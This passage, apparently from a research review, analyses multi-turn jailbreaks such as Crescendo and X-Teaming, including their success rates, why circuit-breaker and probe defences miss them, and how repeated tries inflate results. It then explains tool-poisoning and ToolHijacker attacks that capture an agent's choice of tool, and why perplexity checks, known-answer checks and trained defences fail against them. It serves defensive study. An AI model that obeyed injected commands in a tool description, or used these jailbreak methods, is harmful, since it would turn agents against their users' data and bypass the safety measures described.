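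Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker model. The researchers contrast this with the 3.8% average for unseen single-turn attacks, but the figures come from different tests. Zou and colleagues measured the 3.8% average on other tasks with another judge, and it includes requests with no attack.

It is fairer to compare how much the defence helped in each setting. Circuit breakers reduced the average single-turn success rate by about 90%. They reduced Crescendo's success rate by about 16%, from 64.2% on the ordinary model to 54.2%. With at most 200 attempts per model, that difference of ten percentage points is about twice its standard error, so the true benefit could be close to zero or twice as large as measured.

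The results for single tasks are noisier still. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for obtaining a firebomb manual, hardly changed for a drug recipe, and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions for converting a firearm. The researchers describe 20 attempts per task, but a rate out of 20 is always a multiple of 5%, so some attempts must have been left out of the count.

### The same reply with more history in front of it

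To find out why the protection failed, the researchers examined five successful conversations. They conducted these by hand because the automated judges' verdicts didn't always match the researchers' definition of success.

They used probes, small classifiers that take a model's representations as input instead of its text. They trained one probe for each model on replies to single requests, using 2,400 examples from each of the harmful and ordinary sets that Zou and colleagues had used. The probes correctly labelled 99.7% of test tokens for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the circuit-breaker model. Those figures probably overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers divided the data at random by token, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets.

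Next they took the final, harmful reply from each conversation and passed it to the model unchanged, first with only the last request before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, they measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe labelled harmful. Since the reply was identical throughout, any change in that share had to come from the history.

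The share labelled harmful tended to fall as the history grew, in both models. The steepest drop usually came when the researchers restored just one earlier turn. The conversation about a firearm was an exception, perhaps because the training set contained little like it. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt version of the request, the share rose considerably in every conversation.

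This undercuts the argument for circuit breakers. The same words have different representations after different conversation histories, so the representation of a harmful reply evidently depends on how the attacker obtained it. A defence that disrupts the representations typical of harmful replies in single exchanges may therefore fail to disrupt those at the end of a Crescendo conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each request contains too little explicit harm to move the model's representations out of a "benign" region, so they remain there even at the last turn, when the model has all the context it needs.

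The probe results don't fully establish that account. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a probe measures harmfulness or some other difference between its training examples and a Crescendo conversation. A probe trained on short exchanges might label almost any reply benign once enough text comes before it. Putting unrelated, harmless history before the same replies would have helped to test this, but the study didn't do so. Defenders face much the same problem either way, because a detector trained on single exchanges becomes unreliable in long ones.

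It is also uncertain how well such a probe would work as a safeguard. Zou and colleagues tried probes as an alternative to circuit breakers, with a rule that stopped the reply as soon as one token looked harmful. That rule could stop a reply even if the probe flagged only a few of its tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the share of flagged tokens, so their results don't show how many Crescendo replies the rule would catch.

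### Whether it matters who wrote the history

In an ordinary chat, markers separate the user's text from the model's. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed that distinction by pasting the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The probe readings were nearly identical to those for the real conversation. The attack still generally worked, although the model refused the firearm request.

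In these five conversations, it made almost no difference whether the earlier replies appeared as the model's own. It should have mattered if the model complied because it had already agreed to smaller requests, as the foot-in-the-door comparison suggests. The result therefore favours the simpler explanation that models continue patterns.

Pasting the history is a poor attack in practice, because the attacker would also have to write the model's replies, and any input filter could scan them. But the experiment does show that reading everything at once doesn't protect a model by itself, since the model had the entire escalation in one message and still tended to comply.

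In a further test, the researchers kept the conversation's structure but blocked the model's earlier replies from influencing the final one. For the drug recipe, the probe then labelled more of the final reply harmful, so the earlier replies had been making it look benign to the probe. The change was much smaller in other conversations, where the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence. So Crescendo's profanity experiment, in which the model's accumulated text had a large effect, may not be typical of every task.

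All of this comes from five conversations, one attack and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. The direction of the effect was fairly consistent across the five conversations, but we can't tell from them how common the effect is.

### What newer measurements change

In a broader study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from three developers. They generated the conversations from 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, with 20 attempts at each harmful goal under each attack. They then tested their measurements on 100 other goals.

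They found a "direction" for harmfulness by taking the difference between the average representation for the harmful goals and the average for the harmless goals. They could then score a new conversation by how far its representation lay along that direction. They took most of these measurements at the last token of the attacker's message, before the model replied.

Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, especially with directions derived from multi-turn attacks. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by hiding harmfulness from the model's internal representations. Their conclusion is compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the reply with probes trained on single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez examined the attacker's message and got their strongest results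 from directions learned from conversations. A probe trained on the wrong examples could miss information about harm that is present in the model.

If so, the model's compliance needs explaining. Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found it only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. A model might thus represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse. The evidence is correlational, because they didn't alter the representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

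Husieva and Alvarez also note a more mundane possibility, that later messages simply state the harmful aim more explicitly. Their multi-turn directions come from comparing attacks on harmful goals with ordinary dialogues about harmless ones, so they may partly capture the style of an attack. The uneven transfer between attacks also suggests this. Directions usually worked best on the attack they came from, and those from X-Teaming had little in common with those from the other two attacks. Rahman and colleagues had seen similarly limited transfer in behaviour, when a model trained on ActorAttack conversations remained highly vulnerable to X-Teaming.

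The study also qualifies the result about pasted histories. Harmful and harmless cases generally became harder to separate when Husieva and Alvarez compressed a conversation into one user message, and also when they removed the history. The boundaries between turns therefore seem to contain some information, at least at the end of the attacker's message. The content of the history still plausibly matters more than who wrote it, but "nearly identical" is too strong as a general rule.

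*TrajGuard* (2026), which studied jailbreaks in general rather than escalating ones, found that a model's representations often lay in the benign region at the end of the prompt and drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote its reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, found that finished Crescendo replies still lay closer to the benign examples. The two studies' methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a detector that relies on this drift would need testing on long escalations before being used against them.

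### Training detectors on conversations

These studies suggest including conversations in a detector's training data. *NeuroFilter* (2026) goes further and argues that a probe must track how representations shift from turn to turn. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the simpler remedy in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using data that included artificial conversations that began innocently and became explicitly malicious, as well as harmless conversations about security that developed in a similar way.

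| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, score averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Simple probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| The team's selected probe | 8.58% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 8.58% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

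The simple probe in the top row has the same weakness as Corll's weighted average. It averages over every token, so the many harmless tokens dilute the few telling ones. Taking the highest running average fixes that and catches nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless security conversations, because they contain much the same signal as the attacks.

The selected probe combines attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others, with a maximum over short stretches of text. It is much better balanced, but it still missed about three times as large a share of multi-turn attacks as of short ones. Part of that gap may come from the alarm thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues tuned only on short examples, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A service with other priorities could catch more attacks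 by accepting more false alarms.

The attacks in this test also became explicit by the end, which gave every detector explicit content to find. A Crescendo conversation doesn't have to become explicit, so it would probably be harder for all four detectors to catch.

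## How much the extra turns matter

Crescendo's inventors credit its success to escalation, in which each reply makes the model more likely to grant the next request. The resampling hypothesis is a simpler explanation. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An attacker who sends five messages has five chances to get an answer, and a multi-turn attack might succeed more often than a one-message attack for that reason alone.

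*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer when the attacker resends the request unchanged. Some of the extra successes from resending may be spurious, because more samples also give an automated judge more incoherent replies to pass by mistake. But an informal manual review still put success at about 42% of the goals, which suggests that many were real.

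### What repeated tries would achieve on their own

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success rises quickly and then flattens, because another try only helps if all the earlier ones failed. The middle column of the table shows this for p = 0.35. In the last column, the average chance on the first try is still 35%, but half the requests have a 60% chance and the other half only 10%.

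| Tries | All requests at 35% | Half at 60%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 52% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 82% | 66% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% |

The mixed set ends with fewer successes because the easy requests soon succeed and later tries go mostly to the hard ones. For any given average success rate on the first try, independent repetition produces the most successes when every request is equally hard. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate rather than a prediction.

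Measured curves fall well below that ceiling. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several collections of multi-turn attacks up to ten times each. One collection, by human testers, succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 48.8% of the time on the first try, 71.9% within five tries and 77.5% within ten. The formula would have given 96% within five and almost 100% within ten. The automated judge agreed with human raters on 93% of a sample of this model's replies to the MultiBreak attacks, so the shape of the curve is probably real. Each try was a whole conversation, so repetition also helps attackers who escalate.

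### Two comparisons that favour longer conversations

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports a success rate of 86% within five turns against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 35% for a single turn. The paper attributes the difference to an attacker who gradually steers the conversation while the model's defences wear down. But the longer attack also had up to five chances to succeed, stopping at its first success, while the single-turn attack had only one. As the table shows, five independent tries at 35% each could reach 88% without any steering.

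Resampling alone may not explain the result. Independent retries would reach 86% only if the requests were almost equally hard, and the human-written collection suggests that they usually aren't. If the requests varied in difficulty as much as those in the table's last column, retries would reach 70%, leaving 16 points unexplained. Feedback is one possible explanation, since the attacking program read each refusal before rewriting its request. Giving the same program five fresh conversations of one message each would have separated the effects of resampling and feedback.

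AutoAdv is also a poor test of the kind of escalation Crescendo uses. It opens with a disguised version of the forbidden request and tries again after each refusal, so its success tells us more about the effect of persistence than about the effect of starting with harmless messages.

Song and colleagues gave conversations and one-message prompts one attempt each, and found that the advantage of conversations grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where one-message prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%, apparently in percentage points.

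Both methods got the same number of attempts, but a six-turn conversation still draws six replies from the model. The one-message prompts also came from a separate attack program, whereas the conversations had entered the benchmark only after succeeding against test models. Picking the categories with the lowest one-message scores probably widened the gap further, because some of those scores will have been low by chance. However, Song and colleagues fixed the messages in advance, so feedback from refusals can't explain the gain, which supports the escalation view.

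### Search budgets and scoring rules

How testers score a conversation can matter as much as its length. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested multi-turn attacks on five models using 159 HarmBench tasks. When they counted a success in any of the first ten replies, rather than only in the final reply, the average success rate of an attack called GOAT rose from 17.6% to 63.0%. Crescendo's rose only from 42.8% to 47.9%.

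Scoring only the final reply doesn't remove the benefit of extra tries from an attack that stops once it succeeds, such as Crescendo. Crescendo uses a judge during the conversation and stops when the judge marks a reply as successful, so its final reply is usually the successful one. GOAT has no such judge and can continue past a success, so its final reply may not be the successful one.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tried to separate the quality of an attack from the amount of searching it does. They divided each attack into parts: the judge, the overall strategy, the writing of each message, the revision of failed messages, and the rules for retrying, restarting or stopping. They then ran five attacks on the same 159 tasks, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. In a second run they allowed ten exchanges, three retries per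 turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
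| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |

X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost about half their success under the smaller budget. Both can abandon a failing plan and start another, so much of their original score came from trying multiple plans. Foot-in-the-Door kept most of its success until the stricter judging, which suggests the original judge was lenient. Crescendo's success barely changed under the smaller budget. But that budget still allowed ten exchanges, ten times what a one-message attack gets, so this result can't show that Crescendo's escalation beats ten separate attempts.

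Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when they replaced its message-writing component with one from another attack. Changing the revision and retry rules had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict conditions, both write each message after reading the model's latest reply, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain their higher scores. If so, the extra turns help partly by giving the attacker information that plain resampling or a fixed escalation would not use.

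Another of their tests supports resampling at a larger scale. They ran Crescendo's fixed strategy repeatedly, with random variation in the wording, and compared it with X-Teaming, which began each run with a different strategy. Crescendo reached a high success rate in fewer runs, but X-Teaming eventually did about as well.

### One message or several

Multi-turn attacks show little advantage over one-message attacks when results are averaged across several models. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares three one-message attacks with four multi-turn attacks that don't require training the attacker. Averaged across three target models and three sets of requests, success rates ranged from 20% to 41% for the one-message attacks and from 22% to 38% for the multi-turn attacks.

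But on gpt-oss-20b, the most resistant of the three models, the best one-message attack succeeded on 3.8% of HarmBench tasks, compared with 40.9% for ActorAttack and 36.5% for X-Teaming. Five independent tries at 3.8% would reach 18% at most. This is some of the better evidence that extra turns do more than give the attacker more tries, but it isn't conclusive, because different programs wrote the prompts and the number of queries behind each attempt varied. Crescendo succeeded on only 10.7% of tasks, so using several turns doesn't guarantee success on such a model.

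*David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes a closer comparison, in which researchers trained an attacking model against an AI agent. The attacker's peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 73.1% when it could send only one message but had a larger text allowance, and 77.4% when it had up to three turns. Extra turns added little here, perhaps because training had already taught the attacker which short message was likely to work.

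### Taking turns away from successful attacks

He et al. also tested whether successful attacks needed their earlier turns. They deleted one earlier turn at a time, along with the model's reply, and had the model answer the final message again. The new answer was harmless in 47.1% of cases.

The first figure probably overstates how often the deleted turn was essential, because the model generated new answers and some would have been harmless even with nothing deleted. The second figure can understate how much the turns matter, because two turns may serve the same purpose, so that the attack still works if either is deleted but fails if both are. Crescendo's swear-word experiment avoided the first problem by measuring the probability of compliance directly, and it found that removing one opening turn made a large difference.

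Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, deleted turns from the beginning instead. They kept only the attacker's last k messages and sent them, unaltered, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon, H, is the smallest number of messages that gets as far as the original attack did:

H = min {k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

Here v is the judge's score for the original attack, ṽₖ is the score when only the last k messages remain, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as a match. Dividing the effective horizon H by the original number of messages gives a ratio. If a five-message attack fails with only its last one or two messages but works with its last three, H is 3 and the ratio is 0.6.

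The average ratio was 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five, for 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks from TROJail, which uses a trained attacker, gave similar results. For two-turn X-Teaming attacks, the average was 0.73. The ratio for two turns can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone must have been enough in about 54% of them.

A typical attack needs only about half its messages, which counts against the idea that every step of an escalation prepares the next. But earlier messages evidently mattered in many of these conversations. If the final message of a five-turn attack always worked alone, the ratio of necessary messages to total messages would be 0.2 rather than roughly 0.5.

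A lucky reply can also make a horizon look shorter than it is, and an unlucky one can make it look longer, so Wei and colleagues recommend repeating each replay. Their main caveat is that the deleted turns may have been needed to discover the later ones. X-Teaming bases its fourth message on the model's first three answers, and an attacker without those answers wouldn't know what to write. The effective horizon measures how many turns an attacker needs to repeat an attack, which can be far fewer than they needed to find it.

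### Success rates on 2026 models

In recent baseline tests, Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker for five turns on the 159 HarmBench tasks, then continued the failed conversations for up to five more turns. GPT-4o scored the replies, and only the top score counted as success.

| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
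| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |

X-Teaming's success rate varied widely between models. It was more than three times as high on Gemini 3.8 Flash as on GPT-5.6 Luna, and it reached 80.5% within five turns on the older Llama 3.3 70B.

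X-Teaming's second five turns were less productive than its first five, succeeding on only 15% of the remaining tasks on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The resampling hypothesis predicts this decline when some requests are harder than others, but the failed attempts already in the conversation may also make later ones less likely to succeed. ActorBreaker shows less of a decline. On the same model, its second five turns succeeded on 27% of the remaining tasks, about the same rate as its first five.

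Feng and colleagues report lower success rates for familiar attacks on three other models. On HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded on 3.8% of tasks with GPT-6 Astra, 9.4% with GPT-5.4 and 14.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming ranged from 0% to 6.3%, and a single-message attack that disguises its request never exceeded 1.3%. The best multi-turn attack outperformed the single-message attack, as it did on gpt-oss-20b, but by only five percentage points on GPT-6 Astra.

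The models are much more vulnerable to multi-turn attackers trained specifically against them than the low rates for Crescendo suggest. When Feng and colleagues trained an attacking model against each target, it succeeded on 38.4% of the tasks with GPT-6 Astra, 53.5% with GPT-5.4 and 66.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The same type of attacker, trained only against a small Llama model, had succeeded on 7.5% with GPT-5.4 and 2.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Training against a specific target requires a great deal of access to it.

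Repetition helped the trained attacker too. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 74.2% of the tasks with GPT-6 Astra, or 56.0% according to a second judge. Even unanimous verdicts should be read with some caution. In one published example, all three of the study's judges counted the result as a jailbreak, although GPT-5.4 had offered only a "non-operational" outline for a story and then tidied its layout on request.

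### Repetition and drift as warning signs

If extra turns mostly give an attacker more tries, a detector should look for repetition, such as a user rewording the same request after each refusal. It would also need to compare separate conversations, because a user can open a new chat to try again. The detector should look for drift from a harmless subject towards a harmful one if escalation matters, even when no two messages are alike.

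He and colleagues found that the successful attacks they studied usually drifted, with a safety classifier rating the early messages as safe and the later ones as increasingly harmful. Failed attacks tended either to become harmful too soon or to stay harmless until the end. Drift alone doesn't prove an attack, though, as the false alarms on harmless security conversations in Google DeepMind's probe tests showed.

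Repetition is easier to detect in some attacks than in others. Feng and colleagues scored how much an attacker's messages varied within a conversation, with higher scores for greater variety. On HarmBench, Foot-in-the-Door scored 0.218, Crescendo 0.396, and an attack that splits a request into fragments 0.815. A check for near-copies, like the one in Corll's proxy, therefore has more repetition to detect in Foot-in-the-Door than in Crescendo. The scores can't show where to set an alarm threshold, because they cover only attacks, and ordinary users also ask similar questions several times in a row.

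A detector may have little time to pick up either sign. Half of the trained attacker's successful conversations took two turns or fewer, while its failed ones averaged 5.5 turns on AdvBench and 7.6 on HarmBench. A rule that triggers only after many suspicious turns would therefore catch mainly failed attacks. Those alarms are still useful, because the same user may soon try again.

The effective horizon makes the timing even harder. Someone who has found a working sequence can often drop its first half and send the rest in a new chat, leaving less drift to detect. The repetition will have happened earlier, while they were searching for the sequence, possibly across several conversations. A service that keeps records by account can look for repetition across an account's conversations and for drift within each one.

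## How an agent chooses a tool, and how a description can capture the choice

An attacker who relies on a tool document publishes a tool and never exchanges a message with the agent or its user. The agent later reads the tool's description alongside those of competing tools. The attack works if the agent calls the attacker's tool for the kind of task the attacker intended. How hard this is depends on how the agent chooses a tool.

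### Retrieval and selection

An agent with a handful of tools can read every tool document before it picks one, but with thousands of tools, the documents would usually take up too much of the model's input. Shi and colleagues describe the common two-step solution.

In retrieval, a program called a retriever converts the user's request q and each tool document d into lists of numbers, much like the representations inside a language model. It scores each document by how closely its list matches the request's and keeps the k documents with the highest scores:

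D_k = the k documents d in the library D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

Here f_q and f_d do the converting, and Sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine. In selection, the language model E reads the request together with the shortlist and names one tool, d*:

d* = E(q, D_k)

Neither step involves running the tools or inspecting their code. Both depend on text that the tools' publishers wrote.

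Suppose a library has four weather tools and the retriever keeps two. A user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow.

| Tool | Similarity to the request (invented) | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|
| City forecast | 0.81 | Yes |
| Rain radar | 0.74 | Yes |
| Climate archive | 0.58 | No |
| Wind and tide report | 0.43 | No |

The model reads the top two documents and picks the city forecast. The publisher of the climate archive wants that request. Adding an order to choose the archive wouldn't help, because the archive isn't on the shortlist and the model would never read the order. Suppose the publisher instead rewrites the description around rain forecasts for towns, and the archive's score rises to 0.78. The archive now replaces the rain radar on the shortlist, but sounding relevant may not be enough to make the model choose it over the city forecast.

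### Preferences that need no attacker

Models choose some tools more often than others even when all of them would do the job. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this on ten kinds of task, including weather forecasting. For each, they collected five interchangeable tools and 100 requests. They gave each request to a model five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

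A model with no preference would choose each of K tools equally often. The researchers measured the distance from that even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to tool i. If an agent sent 70% of its requests to one of the four weather tools and 10% to each of the others, δ would be ½ × (0.45 + 3 × 0.15) = 0.45, meaning that 45% of the requests would have to move to other tools for all four to get equal shares. With five tools, δ can't exceed 0.8, the value for a model that always picks the same tool.

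The average δ across the ten tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the seven models tested. The δ for positions in the list varied more, from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Models tended to rely more on the order of the list when no tool stood out.

Of the seven features the researchers examined, the similarity between the request and the tool's description predicted the choice best, but all seven together explained less than 40% of the variation. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved Gemini's choices by 0.34 on the same scale, although the effect varied widely between tasks. Some of the preference may come from training, and reading the tool's document would not reveal that part. After further training on text full of references to one tool, a small Qwen3 model chose that tool for 12.8% of requests, up from 0.6%.

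Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, ran a more controlled experiment on five models from 2026, again without an attacker. They gave each model two, three or five tools that could all carry out a request, and varied one field of the tool documents at a time. They then fitted a model of the choice that separates the effect of the wording from that of the position:

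Pr(choose tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, and γᵢ is the advantage tool i gets from its place in the list. If two tools have equally good positions but different versions of the field, the model is exp(β) times as likely to choose the tool with the first version as the other tool.

In the weather task with three candidates, some descriptions only stated the tool's function, while others also explained its parameters or output. β for the fuller descriptions ranged from 1.02 for GPT-5.4 mini to 2.49 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means they made a tool about 3 to 12 times as likely to be chosen. Tool names rarely made a clear difference. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked the one listed first in at least 92% of trials.

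Parameters had the largest effect. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one in 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was renamed "receiver", they chose the tool in 35% to 51% of trials, close to an even share. The researchers suggest that "recipient_id" signals an internal identifier, which the user hasn't supplied.

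This seems to contradict Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that parameters mattered least. But they scrambled the parameters' descriptions, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. The results are compatible if what a tool requires affects a model's choice more than the text explaining it. In that case, an inspection of only the tool's name and description would miss the parameters, which can decide whether the model chooses it.

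A real difference in capability can override these preferences. When a request required sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose it, even when it was listed second. Wording and position matter most among tools that look equally capable. An attacker can exploit this with a tool that only appears to be capable.

### Commands in a description

The overt way to exploit a tool document is to put commands in it. In April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer reported attacks of this kind, known as tool poisoning, on agents that use MCP. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) recount in *ToolTweak* that instructions in one tool's description could change how an agent used its other tools, letting an attacker read secrets and private messages and send data out. The attack can work even if the agent never chooses the poisoned tool, because the agent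 reads the tool's description while deciding what to call.

A filter can look for commands like these. Someone describing a weather tool has no ordinary reason to tell a model to disregard its instructions, or to call one tool whatever the user asks.

Commands also work poorly when the agent uses a retriever. Shi and colleagues tried five handwritten injections on GPT-4o: a bare order to pick the tool, the same order set off with special characters, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim that the original task was finished, and a mixture of these. They used MetaTool, a collection of 199 tool documents from OpenAI's plugins. The best injection captured 32.14% of requests and the worst 0.43%. The mixture did worse than special characters alone.

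The researchers attribute these low rates to retrieval. A command has little in common with a question about tomorrow's weather, so the retriever seldom puts it on the shortlist. The order added to the climate archive fails for the same reason.

### Winning both steps

An attacker can capture the choice covertly by writing a tool description that the retriever ranks highly and the model then prefers, without giving the model any command. Shi and colleagues presented their version, ToolHijacker, at the NDSS security symposium in 2026. They assume that the attacker knows what kind of task to target but can't see the users' requests, the competing tools, the retriever or the model.

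They chose seven tasks from MetaTool and seven from ToolBench, a much larger collection. For each task, they added one malicious tool document to the library and tested 100 differently worded requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the agent picked the malicious tool. For GPT-4o on MetaTool, the rate was 96.43%, or 675 of 700 requests. Without the attack, GPT-4o picked a suitable tool every time.

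The attack has two versions, one of which produces more natural prose. The table shows results on GPT-4o for both versions and for PoisonedRAG, an automated attack that other researchers had designed for systems that retrieve documents.

| Injection | MetaTool (199 tools) | ToolBench (9,650 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten command | 32.14% | 29.71% |
| PoisonedRAG | 37.29% | 80.00% |
| ToolHijacker, more natural wording | 96.43% | 85.14% |
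| ToolHijacker, less natural wording | 91.86% | 84.43% |

ToolHijacker outperformed handwritten commands by a wide margin in both collections. It outperformed PoisonedRAG by a wide margin only on MetaTool, so a purpose-built attack isn't always necessary. Across the eight models tested on MetaTool, the more natural version's success rate ranged from 83.43% of requests with Claude 3 Haiku to 99.71% with Llama 3.3 70B.

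The malicious document must win both steps, so its overall success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen, if shortlisted)

ToolHijacker's description has one part aimed at each factor. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately, on a single MetaTool task with GPT-4o and a shortlist of five. These are the results for the more natural version, with the last column calculated from the other two:

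| Text in the description | Shortlisted | Chosen | Chosen, if shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With only the retrieval part, the tool was always on the shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it far less often than the 20% an even split would give, evidently because it had better options. With only the selection part, GPT-4o picked the tool almost every time it appeared, but the retriever left it out of about a third of the shortlists.

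The parts have less distinct roles in the less natural version. Its selection part alone reached the shortlist 99% of the time, but GPT-4o chose it for only 16% of requests. The general point still holds, but we can't tell from one task how much each part usually contributes.

Shortening the shortlist offers little protection. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked document, the more natural version ranked first for 89% of requests, leaving the model no alternative.

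### Why the defences failed

Shi and colleagues' agent used a common defence throughout. Its prompt repeated the original instructions after the tool documents, so the model read the instructions last. This can help against a document written to replace the instructions, but ToolHijacker's documents aren't written to do that. The model can follow the repeated instruction to choose the most suitable tool and still choose the attacker's.

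They then tested three detectors on the tool documents. Each test used the seven malicious documents for one collection and one version of the attack, so a reported miss rate of 85.71% means the detector missed six of the seven.

| Detector | Missed: MetaTool, more natural | Missed: MetaTool, less natural | Missed: ToolBench, more natural | Missed: ToolBench, less natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
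| Perplexity of the whole document | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Perplexity of each short stretch | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Known-answer detection checks whether a text can distract a model from an instruction. The operator tells a model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains a command, the model may obey it instead of repeating the phrase, which reveals the injection. But a description of a weather service doesn't tell the model to do anything, so the model repeats the phrase and the detector passes the document, as it did with all 28 malicious documents.

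Measuring the perplexity of the whole document caught one of the 28. Measuring it in short stretches, where a few odd words affect the score more, caught six. Five of those were in the less natural version, as expected, since the more natural version reads like ordinary prose.

The samples are too small to give precise miss rates. A check that missed six of seven malicious documents could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 40% to almost 100%. False alarms are easier to measure because there were far more benign documents. On ToolBench, the check on short stretches flagged 2.99% of the benign documents, or nearly 290 tools, and caught at most two malicious ones. An operator who investigated every alarm would spend nearly all of that time on benign tools.

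Sneh and colleagues found that the descriptions two models wrote for their ToolTweak attack had lower perplexity on average than the genuine ones. A filter that blocks improbable text would therefore tend to miss them, and one that blocks unusually smooth text would also block careful writers' descriptions. The paper's experiments don't show that a simple perplexity threshold works, although its abstract lists perplexity filtering among defences that reduce bias. The manipulated descriptions were also much longer than the originals, and combining length with perplexity separated the two groups fairly well. That wouldn't carry over to ToolHijacker, whose documents are about as long as benign ones.

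The last two defences Shi and colleagues tested, StruQ and SecAlign, change the model instead of checking the documents. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in a trusted part of its input and ignore any in the rest. SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over ones that follow an injected instruction, and had cut the success rate of other injections to near zero. Against ToolHijacker, the models trained with StruQ still chose the malicious tool for 92.71% to 99.71% of requests, and those trained with SecAlign for 87.43% to 96.71%.

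These models may be doing what they were trained to do. They ignore instructions found in data, but they have to use the data in the tool documents to choose a tool. A model that disregarded every description as untrusted would have no basis for choosing.

An agent could avoid the problem by limiting the model's role in the choice. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a small model list the tools that can handle a request, then picking one of them at random. In their tests, over 99% of the tools the small model listed were suitable, and it listed 89% of the suitable ones. They designed this method to make ordinary selection fairer and didn't test it against attackers. It should stop a tool with a persuasive description from getting more than an equal share of requests, but an attacker's tool that looked suitable would still get that share, and the attacker could get a larger total share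 by publishing several such tools.

### Private data, market share and crowded shortlists

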